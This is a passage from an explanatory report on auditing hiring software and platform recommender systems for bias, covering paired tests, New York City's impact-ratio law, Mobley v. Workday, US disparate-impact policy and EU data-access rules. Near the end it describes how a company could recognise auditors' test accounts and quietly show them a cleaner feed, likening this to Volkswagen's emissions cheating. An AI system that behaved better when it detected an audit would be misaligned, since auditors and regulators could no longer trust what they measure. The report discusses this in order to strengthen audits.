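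A person may make the final decision. A biased order within a shortlist may have no effect if recruiters interview everyone on it, and even a fair shortlist won't help women if recruiters call only the men. Kohler-Hausmann makes a similar point about police departments, where racial disparities in stops can come from the combination of where commanders send officers, what targets they set and what officers do on the street. No test of a single decision would reveal this combined effect, and Kohler-Hausmann notes that large companies raise the same problem.

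### From a ranking to a social harm

Rezk and colleagues describe an audit of Google Search in the United States, in which advertisements for arrest records appeared more often for names associated with African Americans. The audit showed that the advertisements depended on the name. To show that the advertisements kept someone from getting a job, a researcher would also need evidence that employers searched for applicants' names, noticed the advertisements and rejected applicants because of them.

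An audit of this kind also does not show who was responsible for the difference, and the remedy depends on that. The advertiser might have targeted certain names, users might have clicked more often when the name sounded Black, or Google's software might have amplified a small difference in clicks.

The most direct evidence of harm comes from randomly assigning real people to different versions of a ranking and measuring outcomes such as whether they find work. A skewed ranking doesn't guarantee a measurable effect. In the deactivation experiment before the 2020 US election, even giving up the feed entirely had no measurable effect on polarisation.

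Experiments on individuals can also underestimate harm. Rezk and colleagues point out that harm from search engines may build up over time and involve people who publish content as well as those who search for it. Harm from hiring software could build up too. The 40 women with employment gaps can apply elsewhere if one employer rejects them, but they may not find work at all if every employer in town buys the same software. An experiment at one company would miss this. Researchers could instead compare towns where employers adopted the software at different times.

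Finally, blaming the algorithm requires comparing its results with what would have happened without it. Suppose the employer's human recruiters would have selected 50 of the 100 women and 90 of the 100 men. The software selects 60 women and 90 men, so it raises women's chances by ten percentage points, though its rule about employment gaps may still be unjustified.

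## What the law asks of audits and who gets access

New York City requires employers to audit their hiring software for bias, but the auditor only has to count how many people from each group the software selected. In Europe, large platforms have to assess the harm their recommender systems might do, and some researchers have a right to the platforms' data. Neither set of rules specifically requires a perturbation audit. Anyone who runs one without the company's permission takes some legal risk.

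### New York City's impact ratio

Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the rules explained in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

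impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

In the earlier example, an employer's software rejects everyone with a gap in employment, and so selects 60 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men. The impact ratio for women is 0.67, although swapping names changes no decisions. *Null Compliance* (2024) explains that in US practice a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, so an audit that calculates the ratio would catch a problem that a name swap misses.

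An impact ratio can also look acceptable when names affect the outcome. In Gao and colleagues' paired test, GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about 92 per cent of applicants with White-coded names and 90 per cent of those with Black-coded names. The names caused that gap, but the impact ratio is 0.98, which is too close to 1 to raise concern. With real applicants, the ratio also can't separate the software's effect from differences in qualifications.

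The median rule can also miss disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, even if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20.

Auditors may also pool records from several employers, even if those employers hire for different jobs. If one employer selects 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, and another does the opposite, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.67 at each employer but 1 in the pooled records. This could easily happen, since Kline and colleagues found that some large companies favoured men and others favoured women.

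The required calculations leave out age and disability. The law also doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws prohibit discrimination. These are minimum requirements, so an auditor could add a paired test, but few employers have a reason to pay for one.

### Few published audits and little enforcement

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for the documents that 391 employers should have posted if the law applied to them. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law, because each employer decides whether its own software is covered. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties if only one gives the software's score more weight than any other factor.

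Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That is weak evidence that hiring software is fair, because employers with worse results have good reason to keep them private. The fine for a single violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more.

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The state auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent never reached the department responsible. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review could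 show how many employers had failed to publish a required one.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That statement isn't very reassuring, because most of the test complaints failed to reach the department.

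Enforcement may get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department responsible for enforcement has a larger budget and a new research division, and that its commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruiting tools and was rejected each time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

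On 16 May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 or over could join. The standard at this stage is low (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025), and the court looks more closely once both sides have gathered evidence (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). In March 2026, Lin also rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law protects only existing employees from disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026).

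The ruling of 22 June 2026 dealt mostly with state law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that applicants who live outside California can sue under its law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Judge Lin also kept a claim that the tools treat medical leave and similar patterns as signs of poor health. She removed an Asian American applicant's race claim and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer, because the plaintiffs hadn't had permission to add them.

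The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring their claims as a class action. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

A paired test could help with some of these claims, but most of them also need records of real applicants.

| Claim | What a paired test could show | What applicant records would have to show |
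|---|---|---|
| The tools disadvantage Black applicants | Whether changing a name or college lowers the score | Whether Black applicants got through less often |
| The tools penalise signs of illness | Whether adding medical leave lowers the score | Whether disabled applicants have such gaps more often |
| The tools disadvantage people over 40 | Whether an earlier graduation date lowers the score | Whether older applicants got through less often |

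Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs argue could have revealed his race (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). An auditor could replace Morehouse with several other colleges of similar standing and see whether the score changes. A change would support a claim of disparate treatment, which Lin has dismissed from this case. A claim of disparate impact depends instead on what happened to applicants as a group.

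The missing records matter most for age. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's argument that the data it handed over contains no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert offered no opinion on causation. A paired test could supply some evidence of causation without anyone's real age, because the auditor chooses the graduation dates on the test applications. Each of the three disputed features would need its own test, since Workday says that two companies built them and that every customer configures them. The plaintiffs would still have to show that older applicants did worse.

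Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. This seems a poor comparison, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections have mostly been rejected, whatever software the employer used. It would be much more informative to compare older and younger applicants' success rates before and after employers switched a feature on.

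### The change in federal policy

In April 2024, the Justice Department and other agencies said in their *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* that existing law applied to automated systems as it did to other practices. A year later, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement.

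The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further in June 2026, concluding that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). In its view, the law prohibits only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and employers could defend a practice by showing only that it was rational or convenient for a valid business purpose.

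That opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts, and private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue. If courts adopted it, plaintiffs would rarely win with impact ratios alone, and perturbation tests would become more useful as evidence of causation, though they might not be enough. Even if an auditor proved that the rule about employment gaps caused the whole difference between men and women, the employer could keep the rule by calling it convenient.

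In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) defends the older approach, arguing that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. A paired test can show what a score depends on, but not whether the score predicts good work.

### The EU's rules for hiring software and platforms

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. Developers will have to check their training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight, and employers will have to tell applicants that they are using the software. The Act does not set an impact ratio or require paired tests. Developers of hiring software can generally assess their own compliance. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states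 agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on online platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Its definition of a recommender system, which Meßmer and Degeling quote, includes any system that determines the order or prominence of what users see, including in search results. Article 34 requires these large platforms to assess, at least once a year, whether their services endanger such things as elections, fundamental rights or the wellbeing of minors. Article 37 requires them to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they have met their obligations.

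Neither article specifies which inputs to change or how much change in a ranked list is too much. Meßmer and Degeling warned in 2023 that a lack of detailed procedures could lead to "audit-washing", where platforms use audits to legitimise themselves. The European Commission issued rules for auditors later that year, but auditors still have to turn a broad risk into something they can measure.

Meßmer and Degeling propose writing scenarios that name the person affected, the harm and the part of the platform involved. In one, a young adult in a personal crisis sees an excessive amount of content about self-harm. An auditor could test this with two sets of accounts, only one of which lingers on such posts, and repeat the test after the platform says it has fixed the problem. Auditors can also compare a recommender with the version that doesn't profile the user, which Article 38 requires the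 largest platforms to offer.

### How researchers get data in Europe

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest platforms. The first covers public material, such as posts and view counts, and is open to non-profit groups as well as universities.

The second covers internal data and is harder to use. A researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, and show that the data is necessary and will be secure. The national regulator where the platform has its EU base then decides whether to demand the data. For many of the biggest platforms, that regulator is Ireland's. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes because it doesn't have the data or because releasing it would seriously threaten security or trade secrets.

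Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The project must concern risks in the EU, so an audit of an American election might not qualify. Article 40 grants access to data, but this doesn't include permission to change an input and rerun the system. However, the data can include results from the platform's own experiments on millions of real users, which may be enough to answer the auditor's question.

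In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which was failing to give researchers access to public data. X's terms prohibited even eligible researchers from scraping that data. Two months earlier, the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok put researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data.

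### The legal risk of test accounts

Most platforms' terms of service prohibit false identities and automated browsing, and test accounts usually need both. Sandvig and colleagues avoided test accounts in 2014 because breaking those terms might have been a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2016, Sandvig and several other researchers sued the government over that law. They wanted to create fictitious profiles on job sites to test for discrimination.

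In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that breaking a website's terms of service isn't enough to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It dismissed the case because the researchers no longer faced prosecution for their planned research. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly the following year, in *Van Buren v. United States*.

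Those decisions don't stop a company from closing an auditor's accounts or suing for breach of contract. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. An auditor who collects other people's posts may also have to comply with privacy law.

Several proposals would create a safe harbour, which protects research that follows agreed rules. In 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to change its terms so that journalists and researchers could collect public data automatically and use temporary research accounts. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill first introduced in the US Senate in 2021, would protect such research by law. For AI models, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed in 2024 that developers promise not to sue people who test their systems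 in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters for paired tests because an auditor needs an account to submit résumés.

If a safe harbour required auditors to register their accounts, the company would know which accounts to treat well.

### When a company can recognise the audit

A company that can distinguish an auditor's queries from ordinary ones could answer them differently. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, programming them to reduce emissions when the software detected a laboratory test. TikTok's bot detection stopped many of Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts, so platforms can recognise some test accounts. A platform could instead show such accounts a cleaner feed, which would be much harder for the auditor to notice than a block.

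Independent data access lets auditors check test results against what real people received. If test accounts that search for nursing jobs are shown many of them, but people with similar histories aren't, the auditor should suspect that the platform is treating the test accounts differently or that the accounts are unrealistic.

Data that a company supplies can be wrong. In 2021, researchers learned that a dataset Facebook had given them left out about half of its US users. Records donated by volunteers don't depend on the company's honesty, but the volunteers may not be typical. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can go further by inspecting a platform's premises and requiring it to explain its algorithms. It could ask, for example, why two apparently similar accounts received different lists.
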